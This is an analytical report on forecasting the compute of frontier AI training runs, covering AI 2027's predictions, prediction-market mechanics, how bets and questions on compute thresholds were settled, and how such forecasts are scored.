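| Fictional model | Training ends | Forecast (FLOP) | Highest public estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 10^27 | 4.6×10^26 (Grok 3) |
| Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4×10^27 | 5×10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2×10^28 | 9.4×10^26 so far (GPT-6 Astra) |

The forecast for Agent-0 was about twice the real record, and the one for Agent-1 was eight times too high. An unpublished run might narrow the second gap but is unlikely to close it. Agent-2's figure will come true only if a developer finishes a run about 20 times the size of Astra's by the end of March.

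The error did not come from the supply of chips. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Epoch's figures for the start and end of that year imply an average of about 900,000 for OpenAI. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25x a year, which is slower than the 3.3x that Epoch has measured.

Dean was wrong about how a company would use its chips. He assumed that it would spend its entire training budget, 40% of its compute, on a single model, and only 5% on research experiments in 2025. OpenAI gave Astra about 14%, and Epoch's finding for 2024 suggests that experiments take far more than 5%. Dean had called this part "a best guess not an informed forecast", unlike the parts on chip production and ownership, which did well.

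AI 2027 also predicted that OpenBrain's new data centres, once running, could train a model with 10^28 FLOP. Colossus 2 can do that in a run of nearly nine months, so the forecast of capacity has been far more accurate than the forecast of training runs.

AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reached a similar verdict in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that compute growth was "mostly on pace", possibly except for the largest training run. Its best guess in early 2026, which it stressed was uncertain, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5. Epoch's figures conflict with that guess, putting Grok 4 at nearly eight times the compute of GPT-4.5. The difference is much smaller if OpenAI's pretraining run at the time used about 3×10^26 FLOP, as Dean had assumed.

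AI Futures Project judged that, across all its numerical predictions, the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The largest training run is further behind than that. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 11 months from publication to the end of Agent-1's training would become about 17, ending in September 2026, the month Astra was released. But Astra's training run is estimated to be only about a quarter the size of Agent-1's.

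### Deliberate delays and new laws

All these dates assume that a developer trains as soon as it has the chips and a good reason to use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

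A six-week difference in when training starts can change whether a model meets a forecasting question's deadline. Suppose Anthropic's next model will pass 10^27 FLOP, pretraining takes three months, and release follows two months later, as with Astra. A start in early December would have led to a release in early May 2027, in time for RAND's question about models published before 1 June, but a start in mid-January leads to a release in mid-June, after the deadline. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so the gap between training and release may be longer than Astra's.

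A delay can also make the run bigger. If a company's fleet grows 3.3x a year, it has about 15% more computing power after six weeks. A run planned at 9×10^27 FLOP but delayed by six weeks could use slightly more than 10^28 FLOP in the same number of days. For a question about size, the effect of a delay therefore depends on whether the developer uses the new chips or keeps to its original plan.

Most questions ask about the first run by any developer, so a delay at one company matters less. Suppose that four developers each have a 20% chance of releasing a 10^28 FLOP model by 30 June 2028. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

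1 − 0.8^4 = 59%.

If one developer's delay lowers its chance from 20% to 17%, the total falls only from 59% to 57.5%. Real developers depend on the same chip factories and watch one another's results, so their chances aren't independent. The total is therefore lower than 59% even if each still has a 20% chance, and one company's decision may be a sign of what the others will do. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's postponement came within four months of each other. A sensible forecast would add about a month of deliberate delay, with some chance of much more.

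A law could affect every developer at once. The forecaster needs the chance that such a law takes effect in time and the chance of the run if it does. If a law held all four developers back enough to reduce each one's chance to 8%, the total would be 28%. With a 10% chance of that law, the forecast becomes

0.9 × 59% + 0.1 × 28% = 56%.

The 10% should refer to a law in force before the run, since a bill can fail at the last step, as California's SB 1047 did. The law's effect on the date would also depend on its content. A requirement to get approval before release would delay the release but not the training run, and might lead a company to keep a very large model for internal use. A rule that applied only above 10^28 FLOP would give developers a reason to stop just short of that threshold, so the first run above it could come much later than the chips would allow.

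## Reading forecasts from crowds and prediction markets

Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Manifold each combine many people's opinions into a single number. They do it in different ways, so the same opinions can produce a different forecast on each site.

### How each site gets its number

On Metaculus, people forecast probabilities without staking money. The site displays the median of their forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the site shows 60%. It would still show 60% if the lowest forecaster dropped to 1%, so a few extreme answers have little effect. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its author renews it. RAND's question on 10^27 FLOP was meant to stay open for 20 months, so a forecast on it would expire after two months.

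RAND started with the plain mean of all forecasts and planned to give more weight later to people with good track records, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). A mean is more sensitive than a median to forecasters who don't know the answer. If four forecasters enter 95% and a fifth, who has no idea, enters 50%, the median is 95% but the mean is 86%.

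The probability Manifold shows for a question is the price of a Yes share. Traders use play money called mana (Ṁ) to buy Yes or No shares, which pay Ṁ1 each if they turn out right. They mostly trade against an automated pool of shares, and the price of Yes is the number of No shares in the pool divided by the total. Manifold's *Maniswap* gives the example of a pool with 3 Yes and 2 No shares, which makes the price 40%. When a trader spends Ṁ1 on Yes, the pool converts it into one Yes and one No share, then gives the trader enough Yes shares to bring the product of the pool's Yes and No counts back to 6. The trader gets 2 Yes shares, which leaves 2 Yes and 3 No in the pool and raises the price to 60%.

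A Manifold price depends most on the people who bet the most, and someone who agrees with the price has no reason to bet.

### What real-money exchanges list

No real-money exchange appears to list a contract on the size of a training run, but the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on the price of computing power (Fortune, 2026). According to Dune, the hourly price of an H100 implied by Kalshi's contracts rose from about $1.70 in March 2026 to about $2.75 in August. A run that cost $700 million at the March price would cost over $1 billion at the August price.

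Other AI contracts attract a lot of money. The Information reports that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, and DeFi Rate counted about $1.95 million traded on which company would have the top model in November 2026. These contracts are easy to settle because a release is public and a leaderboard shows a winner on a fixed day. Nobody publishes training compute that promptly, which is probably why the exchanges don't offer contracts on it.

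### The latest numbers

| Question | Site | Date of figure | Probability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer trains a 10^27 FLOP model before June 2027 | RAND | 27 January 2026 | 86% | not shown |
| Non-American developer does so | RAND | 27 January 2026 | 56% | not shown |
| 10^26 FLOP run in China before 2027 | Manifold | May 2026 | 73% | 13 traders |
| Run costing over $1 billion before the end of 2026 | Manifold | May 2026 | 55% | none |

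All four figures are older than GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with an estimated 9.4×10^26 FLOP. That estimate is a good reason to put the probability for an American developer above 86%. RAND's crowd can no longer raise its forecast, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed and its site is now a read-only archive.

The American figure rose from about 76% at the start of December 2025 to 81% on 17 December, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, although no developer set a new public record in that time. The 81% figure looks reasonable, since the adjusted trend forecast from July 2025, which allowed for scatter and a possible slowdown, gives 83% for the same deadline.

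The 56% for other countries is harder to believe. Every model at the top of Our World in Data's chart is American, and Chinese developers have limited access to the best chips. On Manifold, one trader estimated that a six-month 10^27 run would need about 1.07 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for export to China. The chips would cost $16 billion, before cooling and other costs. The trader thought a determined China could manage this, but it's a lot to expect by June 2027. The individual forecasts that RAND displayed in December and January ranged from 40% to 70% for other countries, compared with 80% to 95% for the United States. The 56% may partly reflect forecasters who didn't know and stayed near 50%.

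The 55% for a $1 billion run isn't a forecast by any crowd. Nobody had traded, so it was still the opening price.

When a page covers several questions, its trader count can overstate how many people traded on any one of them. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 225 traders, but they were spread over dozens of questions. One asked whether Epoch AI would estimate a run above 5×10^27 FLOP during 2026. Around the end of 2025, a trader bet against this at 7%, but very few people could have traded on that question by then.

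Some Metaculus questions also have few forecasters. By June 2026, 98 people had forecast the highest estimated compute by each year, but only eight had answered *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, which is about the largest training run before the world economy grows that fast. Their median was 5.5×10^30 FLOP, in a range from 4.1×10^28 to 1.1×10^39. The top of that range is 27 billion times the bottom, so the median is close to useless.

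### How little it takes to move a price

The rule for Manifold's pool shows how much a bet moves the price. If a market opens at 50% with L mana in the pool, raising the price from p to q costs

L × (√(q ÷ (1 − q)) − √(p ÷ (1 − p))).

The China market had Ṁ150 in its pool. In May 2026 an automated trader found the price at 65% and bet Ṁ25 on Yes. Manifold shows that this raised the price to 70%, which matches the formula. A day later the same bot bet another Ṁ19, which by the formula raised the price to 73%. So one bot moved the price from 65% to the 73% in the table with bets totaling Ṁ44.

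Anyone could have undone this just as cheaply. Manifold offers new users Ṁ1,000, and a bet of about Ṁ59 on No would have moved the price from 73% to 50% if no other trader had a standing order between those prices.

Traders had exchanged Ṁ539 on the China market by then, but past trading doesn't make the price more stable. As Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains, traders keep the shares they bought, so a new bet trades only against the pool and any standing orders. In a busy market, somebody would soon notice a bad price and profit by correcting it, but with 13 traders that could take weeks.

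The $1 billion market was even thinner. It had Ṁ100 in the pool, so a single Ṁ10 bet on No would have lowered its probability from 55% to just under 50%.

### Turning year-end forecasts into a date

Many questions ask for the size of the largest training run by the end of each year, instead of the date when a run will first cross a given compute threshold. Readers can work out a forecast of the date from the answers. For example, the chance that the record is above 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2028 is the chance that a run crossed that threshold in 2028 or earlier.

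Sites usually show a median and two quartiles, with a 25% chance that the answer is below the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it is above the upper one. If the forecast is roughly a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, then

chance of having crossed = Φ(ln(median ÷ threshold) ÷ s), where s = ln(upper quartile ÷ lower quartile) ÷ 1.349.

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.349 is the distance between its first and third quartiles in standard deviations. The threshold in this table is 10^28 FLOP. The forecasts are invented.

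| Year-end | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3×10^27 | 6×10^27 | 1.2×10^28 | 31% |
| 2028 | 9×10^27 | 2×10^28 | 4.4×10^28 | 72% |
| 2029 | 2.4×10^28 | 6×10^28 | 1.5×10^29 | 91% |

For 2027, s is ln(4) ÷ 1.349 = 1.03, and the log of the median is 0.51 below the log of the threshold, so the chance is Φ(−0.50), or 31%. Subtracting each year's chance from the next year's gives the distribution over dates: 31% by the end of 2027, 41% during 2028, 19% during 2029 and 9% later. The median date is about mid-June 2028, when the cumulative chance passes 50%.

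This calculation also exposes inconsistent answers. The largest run so far can't shrink, so the chance that it has passed a given size can't fall from one year to the next. Forecasts can break this rule even when their medians rise every year. Suppose a crowd's median rises from 2×10^28 for 2028 to 3×10^28 for 2029, but its lower quartile falls from 1.2×10^28 to 10^28 because people are less sure about the later year. The chance of having crossed 10^28 is then more than 75% by the end of 2028 but exactly 75% by the end of 2029, which is impossible. Checking that no quartile falls from one year to the next is a quick way to catch such errors. Metaculus treats each year as a separate question, so nothing on the site prevents them.

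Market prices can also be inconsistent with each other. In February 2025, Manifold's lists of related questions showed a 10^26 FLOP run in China at 57% before 2026 and at 53% before 2027. Any run that met the first deadline would also meet the second, so the second price should have been at least as high. The two prices may have come from different days. If they were available together, a trader could have bought No on the first market for Ṁ0.43 and Yes on the second for Ṁ0.53. At least one of the shares would pay Ṁ1, and both would pay if the first run came during 2026. The trader would therefore have made at least Ṁ0.04 on Ṁ0.96, but might have had to wait nearly two years for it, and the pools were so small that even a modest bet would have closed the gap.

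### Why a price can differ from the chance of the run

When a market takes years to resolve, its price can stay far from what traders believe. In February 2026, Manifold's *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* stood at 65% with 24 traders. Suppose a trader thinks the true chance is 80% but can earn 10% a year on other bets. A share that pays Ṁ1 in almost five years is worth only about Ṁ0.63 today, even if it is certain to pay, so this trader should pay at most Ṁ0.50 for Yes and at most Ṁ0.13 for No. No is that cheap only when Yes costs at least Ṁ0.87. The trader therefore does nothing while the price is between 50% and 87%, and it can stay anywhere in that range. The effect is much smaller for a market that closes within months.

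The China market resolves Yes only if a report of the run is published, so a secret run would not count. The chance of a run is therefore the market price divided by the probability that a run would be properly reported. If that probability is 85%, a price of 73% implies an 86% chance of a run. If it is below 73%, a price of 73% is too high even if a run is certain.

Traders on that market argued about both the run and the report. In April 2026, a bot bet Ṁ15 on No with the price at 86%, which took it to about 80%. The bot's own estimate was 68%, and Manifold shows its three reasons:

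- The largest known Chinese run, for DeepSeek-V3, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so a Chinese developer would have to go 33 times higher in nine months.
- Chinese companies' runs abroad wouldn't count.
- Even a successful run on Huawei's chips might never get news coverage with a FLOP figure.

Only the first reason is about how much computation Chinese developers can use for training. It is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and developers had since had more than a year to build a larger model. The other two reasons could make the market resolve No even if a Chinese company trained a 10^26 FLOP model.

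The bot that bet on Yes in May assumed that training compute would grow about 5x a year. It estimated that DeepSeek-V3 and another Chinese model, Qwen-2.5, used 0.15 to 0.30 times the threshold compute, so a developer would need only a three- to sevenfold increase to reach it. In the bot's own figures, Qwen-2.5 used 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which roughly fits that range, but DeepSeek-V3 used only 0.03 times the threshold. Two years of 5x growth from DeepSeek-V3 would reach 8×10^25 FLOP in December 2026, just short of the threshold. The bot also didn't mention offshore training or the need for a report.

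The two bots were probably the same program, in which case it wrote much of the argument on both sides. The May bot mentioned 91 No shares left over from April, and a Ṁ15 bet at the April price would have bought about 89.

Traders also have to predict how a question's judge will rule. The clearest case is Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, where one option was a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025. As the year ended, the market's creator asked traders for evidence on each side. The option still stood at 28% in February and March 2026, when no future event could change the answer.

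The 28% price was a sensible estimate of the chance that a past run had truly crossed the 10^27 threshold. The highest public estimate for a 2025 model was 5×10^26, for Grok 4, which is half the threshold. If that estimate was accurate to within a factor of three, there was about a 15% chance that the true figure was above 10^27. If it was accurate only to within a factor of ten, the chance was about 31%. But the creator would never see the true figure, so a trader who expected the creator to go by published estimates should have sold at 28%, even if they thought xAI had quite possibly crossed the threshold.

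## Settling questions and bets

Whoever settles a question or bet seldom knows how much compute a training run actually used. On a forecasting site, an administrator or the question's author decides the outcome. Two people with a private bet usually have to agree on the outcome themselves, which is harder because each has money on it.

### A 2022 bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave AI a more than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They would win if at most one of seven milestones had been reached by a set date. The table lists the milestones and Barnett's later opinion of each, given when he expected to lose the bet.

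| Milestone | Barnett's later opinion |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | Past scores pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10^30 FLOP, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The trend in compute pointed to a loss |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
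| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer each | Incorrect code could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had thought |
| A robot that loads and empties a dishwasher at close to human speed, breaking nothing | Still a good bet against |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles from Tesla's self-driving software | Not a long distance, since most drivers cover more in a lifetime |

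Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and a LessWrong user called Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500. They asked for 3:1 for 1 January 2030, so Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 and needed a 75% chance of at least two milestones to break even. When Barnett made the 2030 bet, he thought he would probably lose it but considered it worth taking at those odds. After a jump in MATH scores in mid-2022, he lowered his estimates of his chances of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points.

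Some readers objected that the odds didn't test the original claim, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently refuse a bet worth taking only at 75% or more. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so such a person should give them a much higher chance than 30%. That is a fair answer, but the two sides can still disagree about how far short the milestones fall.

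Readers also pointed out that money in 2030 is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before then. They recommended copying the bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Caplan paid Yudkowsky up front and Yudkowsky repays him with winnings if the world survives. Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed replacing one long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

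### How the compute condition worked

If the parties disagreed, the taker would name a training run that seemed to qualify. They would estimate its FLOP with an agreed method, then convert the result to dollars under three rules.

- The price is the lowest of the most recent prices at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for a processor that could have trained the model.
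- The total is in 2022 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index.
- If the run ended more than two years before the ruling, the parties adjust its cost for the fall in computing prices since then. They use either a credible estimate of that fall or 30% a year, whichever favours the taker.

GPT-4 shows how the last rule works. Its training run took about 57 million hours on A100 chips, which would cost $84 million at the $1.475 an hour listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* in summer 2026. The run ended about 3.4 years before the first deadline, and undoing a 30% annual price fall over that period multiplies the cost by about 3.4, to $283 million. GPT-4 would therefore not have met the condition.

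The rules were unusually detailed for a private bet, but they didn't name an arbiter. One of the people who accepted the offer asked for one.

### A British supercomputer and two concessions

In March 2023 the British government announced £900 million for a supercomputer, which newspapers linked to plans for a "BritGPT". A commenter converted this to about $1 billion and told Barnett he might be about to lose. Barnett replied that the money had to go into a single training run. The commenter then quoted the condition, which a lab meets by using "hardware that would cost $1bn" on a run, and asked whether the supercomputer would count once it was working.

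Barnett said no, correctly noting that the detailed rules counted the cost of the run's computation, not the price of the machines. But the one-line version of the condition seems to refer to the machines' purchase price, and the two readings give very different answers. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches $1 billion at $10,000 per chip, and Grace Blackwell chips cost more than that, so Astra would easily qualify on the commenter's reading.

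Another reader was willing to take the 2030 bet if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would void it. OpenAI then revealed that it had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months evaluating it. Somebody asked whether this counted as a slowdown, and the reader couldn't say, because OpenAI had built the model quickly but taken its time releasing it. Anthropic's recent six-week delay would raise the same question.

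Barnett told the commenter that he was thinking of conceding, partly because he didn't want years of people declaring victory early. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% across MMLU's 57 tasks, but that average didn't show that it scored above 80% on each one. Barnett said he didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. He didn't ask Besiroglu to join him, and Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December. Both men paid. One of the winners accepted on condition that they could return the money if the bet turned out the other way.

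Barnett had already publicly reviewed his mistakes. He admitted that training compute was doubling every six months, and that he and Besiroglu would "lose this prediction easily" if the trend continued for another three and a half years. That would be seven doublings, making the largest run 128 times bigger. Barnett could have done this calculation in April 2022 and was shocked that he hadn't.

The admission seems fairly accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which was released before the first deadline, took about 350 million H100-hours to train. That much compute would cost $1 billion at about $2.90 an hour, or a little over $3 after adjusting for inflation. AWS was charging $3.93 for a reserved H100 in March 2025, so Grok 4 would have met the condition unless Google or Microsoft was at least a fifth cheaper or Epoch's estimate was too high.

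Conceding a bet settles who pays, but it doesn't establish which milestones happened. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* kept trading on the original rules after both men had paid, and in February 2025 it still implied an 8% chance that they would win.

### Astra and the $1 billion condition

GPT-6 Astra came out too late for the 2026 deadline, but it would have been the obvious test case for the 2030 bet if the parties had not ended it. The calculation below is this report's own.

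Astra's estimated compute takes roughly 261 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, if each GPU peaks at 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That speed agrees with AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025), which gives 3.6×10^17 FLOP per second for 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic, or twice the 16-bit speed per GPU. At $3.83 per GPU-hour, the run costs $1 billion. Assuming consumer prices are now 15% higher than in 2022, the break-even price in today's money is $4.40.

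Blackwell prices vary a lot. AWS charged $10.58 per GPU-hour for reserved Grace Blackwell capacity in summer 2026. Longer commitments are cheaper, and Holori's price tracker, *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, implies about $6.15 on a three-year plan in March. The lowest on-demand figure is $4.28, for Google's B200 machines in July, but it comes from the blog of Spheron, a vendor, so it is weaker evidence than Google's own price list would be. Google also sells spare "spot" capacity, which it can take back when other customers need it. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists spot discounts of 60% to 91% for most machines.

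| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Astra's cost today | In 2022 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reserved | $10.58 | $2.76 billion | $2.40 billion |
| AWS, three-year plan | $6.15 | $1.61 billion | $1.40 billion |
| Google, on demand | $4.28 | $1.12 billion | $0.97 billion |
| Google, spot, if 60% cheaper | $1.71 | $0.45 billion | $0.39 billion |

The rules call for the lowest price and don't exclude spot capacity, so on a literal reading Astra fails by a wide margin. But a developer could hardly train for months on 100,000 GPUs that Google might reclaim, so a reasonable arbiter would probably exclude spot prices. At Google's on-demand price, Astra passes before the inflation adjustment but fails after it, by so little that a 3% change in almost any input would reverse the result. Even the choice of base month matters, because US prices rose by several percent during 2022 and the rules don't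 specify a month. Barnett later called his use of "2022 dollars" careless.

The choice of processor is also open to argument. Under the rules, it must be "capable of training the model", but it needn't be the one OpenAI used. Google's TPU v6e is roughly as fast as an H100 and costs $1.35 an hour in Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*. A run of Astra's size on those chips would cost a little under $1 billion before adjusting for inflation, and clearly less than $1 billion after.

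The number of GPU-hours is more doubtful. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the run needs half as many, and Astra fails at Google's on-demand price. If OpenAI instead kept 100,000 GPUs busy for six months, it used about 440 million GPU-hours, which cost $1.6 billion in 2022 dollars at that price. An arbiter with good evidence on the number of chips and the length of the run should price the GPU-hours directly, because converting them to FLOP and back adds a guess about utilisation.

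The result also depends on the date of the ruling. The bet was written on the assumption that computing gets cheaper, but AWS raised its reservation prices by about 20% in July 2026, its second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Its reserved H100s now cost 32% more than in March 2025. The rule on older runs would still let the taker assume that prices fall 30% a year. If Google's price were still $4.28 in January 2030, the rules would multiply Astra's cost by 3.4, to about $3.8 billion before inflation. A run that narrowly fails today would then pass easily.

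The other threshold in the condition, 10^30 FLOP, is about 1,000 times Astra's estimated compute. A run that large would cost around $1 trillion at today's prices, so any run would have reached the dollar limit first.

### The annulled 10^26 question

In February 2024, Metaculus opened a question on whether the US government would deem that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The 32 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The recorded result is "Annulled", with no reason given, but the revocation was probably the reason, given the date.

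Metaculus could have left the question open instead of annulling it. The order had required developers to tell the government about models above 10^26 operations, and without it officials had much less reason to say anything about a model's compute. But an agency could still have done so in the remaining 11 months, and if none did, Metaculus could have resolved the question No at the deadline.

Four weeks after the annulment, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch estimates was trained with 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Forecasters who had thought mainly about the size of training runs were right about that, and resolving the question as No would have penalized them for a change in policy. But the question was explicitly about what the government would deem, and the risk that a new president would revoke the order was foreseeable in an election year. Annulment was kinder to forecasters, but it gave no credit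 to anyone who had seen that risk. A sentence in the original rules on how to resolve the question if the order lapsed would have avoided this choice.

### Applying the 10^27 rules to Astra

The RAND question covers models published before 1 June 2027, so Astra's current estimate doesn't settle it. The table shows how the American half would resolve in different cases.

| Case | Result for American developers |
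|---|---|
| Epoch keeps Astra at 9.4×10^26 FLOP and no other eligible model reaches 10^27 | No |
| Epoch raises Astra to 10^27 or more, and OpenAI gives no figure | Yes, as of Astra's release |
| OpenAI states that Astra took 10^27 or more | Yes, as of Astra's release, whatever Epoch's figure |
| OpenAI states a lower figure and Epoch a higher one | Astra doesn't count |
| New information puts a model from before 17 September 2025 at 10^27 or more | The whole question is void |

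The estimate for Astra would have to rise by about 6.4% to go from 9.4×10^26 to 10^27, and ordinary new information could raise it that much. PC Gamer quotes Greg Brockman as saying that this was OpenAI's first run on "more than 100,000 GPUs". If Epoch used exactly 100,000 and the real number was 107,000, the corrected estimate would pass the threshold. It would also pass if the run lasted 117 days instead of 109, or if utilisation was 43% instead of 40%.

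The date would also be slightly awkward to settle, because OpenAI released Astra in stages over several days. RAND relies on the publication date in Epoch's table, so the day Epoch chose would determine which forecasts count.

The most likely cause of a void result is Grok 4, which came out two months before the question opened, but its estimate would have to double. There is a 15% to 31% chance that Grok 4's true figure is above 10^27, but a void result is much less likely than that because somebody would also have to publish the evidence. The rules don't cover evidence about Grok 4 that appears after an administrator has ruled Yes on Astra, and they set no deadline for revisions. RAND promised to wait for Epoch's estimate when a model has none, but Astra has one, so it's unclear whether a revision in August 2027 would still count.

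There is no sign of a ruling since Astra's release, and one may never come, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed. Anyone scoring its archived forecasts will have to apply the rules themselves. They would need to wait until June 2027 to count the American half as a No, because another developer could still release a qualifying model. A void result or a Yes could come sooner.

### Reopening a question after its deadline

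Jacob Pfau's Manifold market on the end of the pretraining era asks whether, before 2026, any leading language model used more compute for fine-tuning, including all reinforcement learning, than for pretraining. When the deadline passed, nobody outside the companies training these models knew the answer, so on 9 January 2026 Pfau reopened the market until the end of 2026, as his original rules allowed. He promised to settle it earlier if someone showed him the FLOP numbers from a 2025 run, and to resolve it N/A, Manifold's form of annulment, if the answer was still unclear.

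Grok 4 was the best candidate. One trader had already congratulated Pfau because of its release and admitted misjudging how fast reinforcement learning would grow. A more cautious commenter considered xAI's published figure suggestive but "pretty weak evidence".

The market stood at 37% in March 2026. Traders get their stakes back if it resolves N/A, so the price is best read as the chance of a Yes given that Pfau rules either Yes or No. On that reading 37% looks low, because one documented run is enough for a Yes, while a firm No requires evidence about every leading model trained from 2023 to 2025. Traders may have expected Pfau to rule No on less evidence, perhaps if Grok 4's figures turned out to be small.

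Pfau's extension has two good features: he announced it before anyone traded, and it has an end.

Reopening a settled question is harder to justify. Metaculus settled its question on GPT-4's compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, an estimate that relies on leaks. If OpenAI published the true number and it were twice as large, the forecasters who had guessed high would have a good case for a correction. Metaculus could easily recalculate their scores. A market would have to take winnings back from people who had already spent them, so it needs a firm date after which its result is final, even if it later proves wrong.

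### A settlement procedure

The steps below suit a judge ruling on a compute threshold, and two people settling a bet can follow them as well.

1. Save a copy of the rules as they stood when the first person made a forecast or put down a stake, with the date of every later clarification. People who acted before a clarification can fairly object if it changed the meaning.
2. Check whether anything voids the question. Do this before looking at the threshold, because a judge who has announced a Yes will find it painful to cancel it.
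3. List every model released in the period that the question covers, including those without a compute figure. For a question on 10^27 FLOP in 2026, the list should include Anthropic's Mythos 5 as well as Astra. A model with no figure usually can't produce a Yes, but the list tells the judge which estimates to look for.
4. Look up each figure in the sources that the rules name, in their order of priority. Save a dated copy of each page, because Epoch may have changed the number by the time somebody appeals.
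5. Compare the figure with the threshold exactly as written. A judge who suspects that Astra really took more than 10^27 FLOP should still rule that 9.4×10^26 falls short. Forecasters knew that the estimate could be wrong and could allow for it in their probabilities.
6. If the rules require a calculation, try the highest and lowest plausible value of each disputed input. Often the answer stays the same and the dispute doesn't matter. If it changes, let a neutral person choose the value, since by then both parties know which one they need.
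7. Publish a draft ruling with the figure, its source and the arithmetic, and allow two weeks for objections. Somebody who stands to lose will check the work more carefully than the judge did.
8. If the evidence is still missing, set one final date and annul the question if nothing has turned up by then. A year is reasonable for training compute. Resolve it No for lack of evidence only if the original rules provided for that.
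9. Pay the winner and record whether the result came from the rules, an annulment or a concession. Barnett's payment is good evidence of what he expected in March 2023, but a researcher counting billion-dollar training runs shouldn't include it as one.

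## Scoring the forecasts and judging their calibration

Forecasts are easy to score once a question is settled, but it is much harder to judge how well people forecast very large training runs, because only a handful of questions about such runs have both a recorded forecast and a result.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower scores are better. In its last forecast, RAND's crowd gave an 86% chance that an American developer would train a 10^27 FLOP model before June 2027. That forecast scores (0.86 − 1)² = 0.02 if the answer is Yes and 0.86² = 0.74 if it is No. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

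Exaggerating doesn't help, on average. If the true chance of a Yes is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second part of the formula is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 95% has an expected score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The first part remains even for a perfect forecaster, who knows the exact chance of the event but not whether it will happen.

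A forecaster can be well calibrated and still score poorly. Someone who gives 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half of them resolve Yes, but the forecasts don't indicate which half. To score well, a forecaster has to move towards 0% or 100% when the evidence justifies it.

Timing also matters, because forecasters change their minds while a question is open. One common method averages the daily scores. A forecaster who says 60% for 100 days and 90% for the last 50 scores 0.11 if the answer is Yes. Another who joins for only the last 50 days and says 90% gets a better score, 0.01, even though both gave the same forecast on those days. A fair comparison uses only the days on which both had a forecast.

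### Scoring a forecast of an amount

The simplest way to check a forecast of an amount is to see where the outcome fell among its quartiles. For the cost of the most expensive training run of 2023, Metaculus forecasters had a median of $128 million and quartiles of about $60 million and $214 million. The result was $178 million, at roughly the 65th percentile. If a forecaster is calibrated, the outcomes of many questions should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with half between the quartiles.

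A forecaster can pass this test with ranges that are too wide to be useful. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, also accounts for their width. It works like a Brier score at every possible threshold. The table uses only four thresholds, for two invented forecasts of the record at the end of 2027. The outcome is 2×10^27 FLOP, which is above the first threshold and below the rest.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Ann's chance that the record is below it | Squared error | Ben's chance | Squared error |
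|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 3×10^27 | 30% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10^28 | 70% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 3×10^28 | 95% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.15 | | 0.43 |

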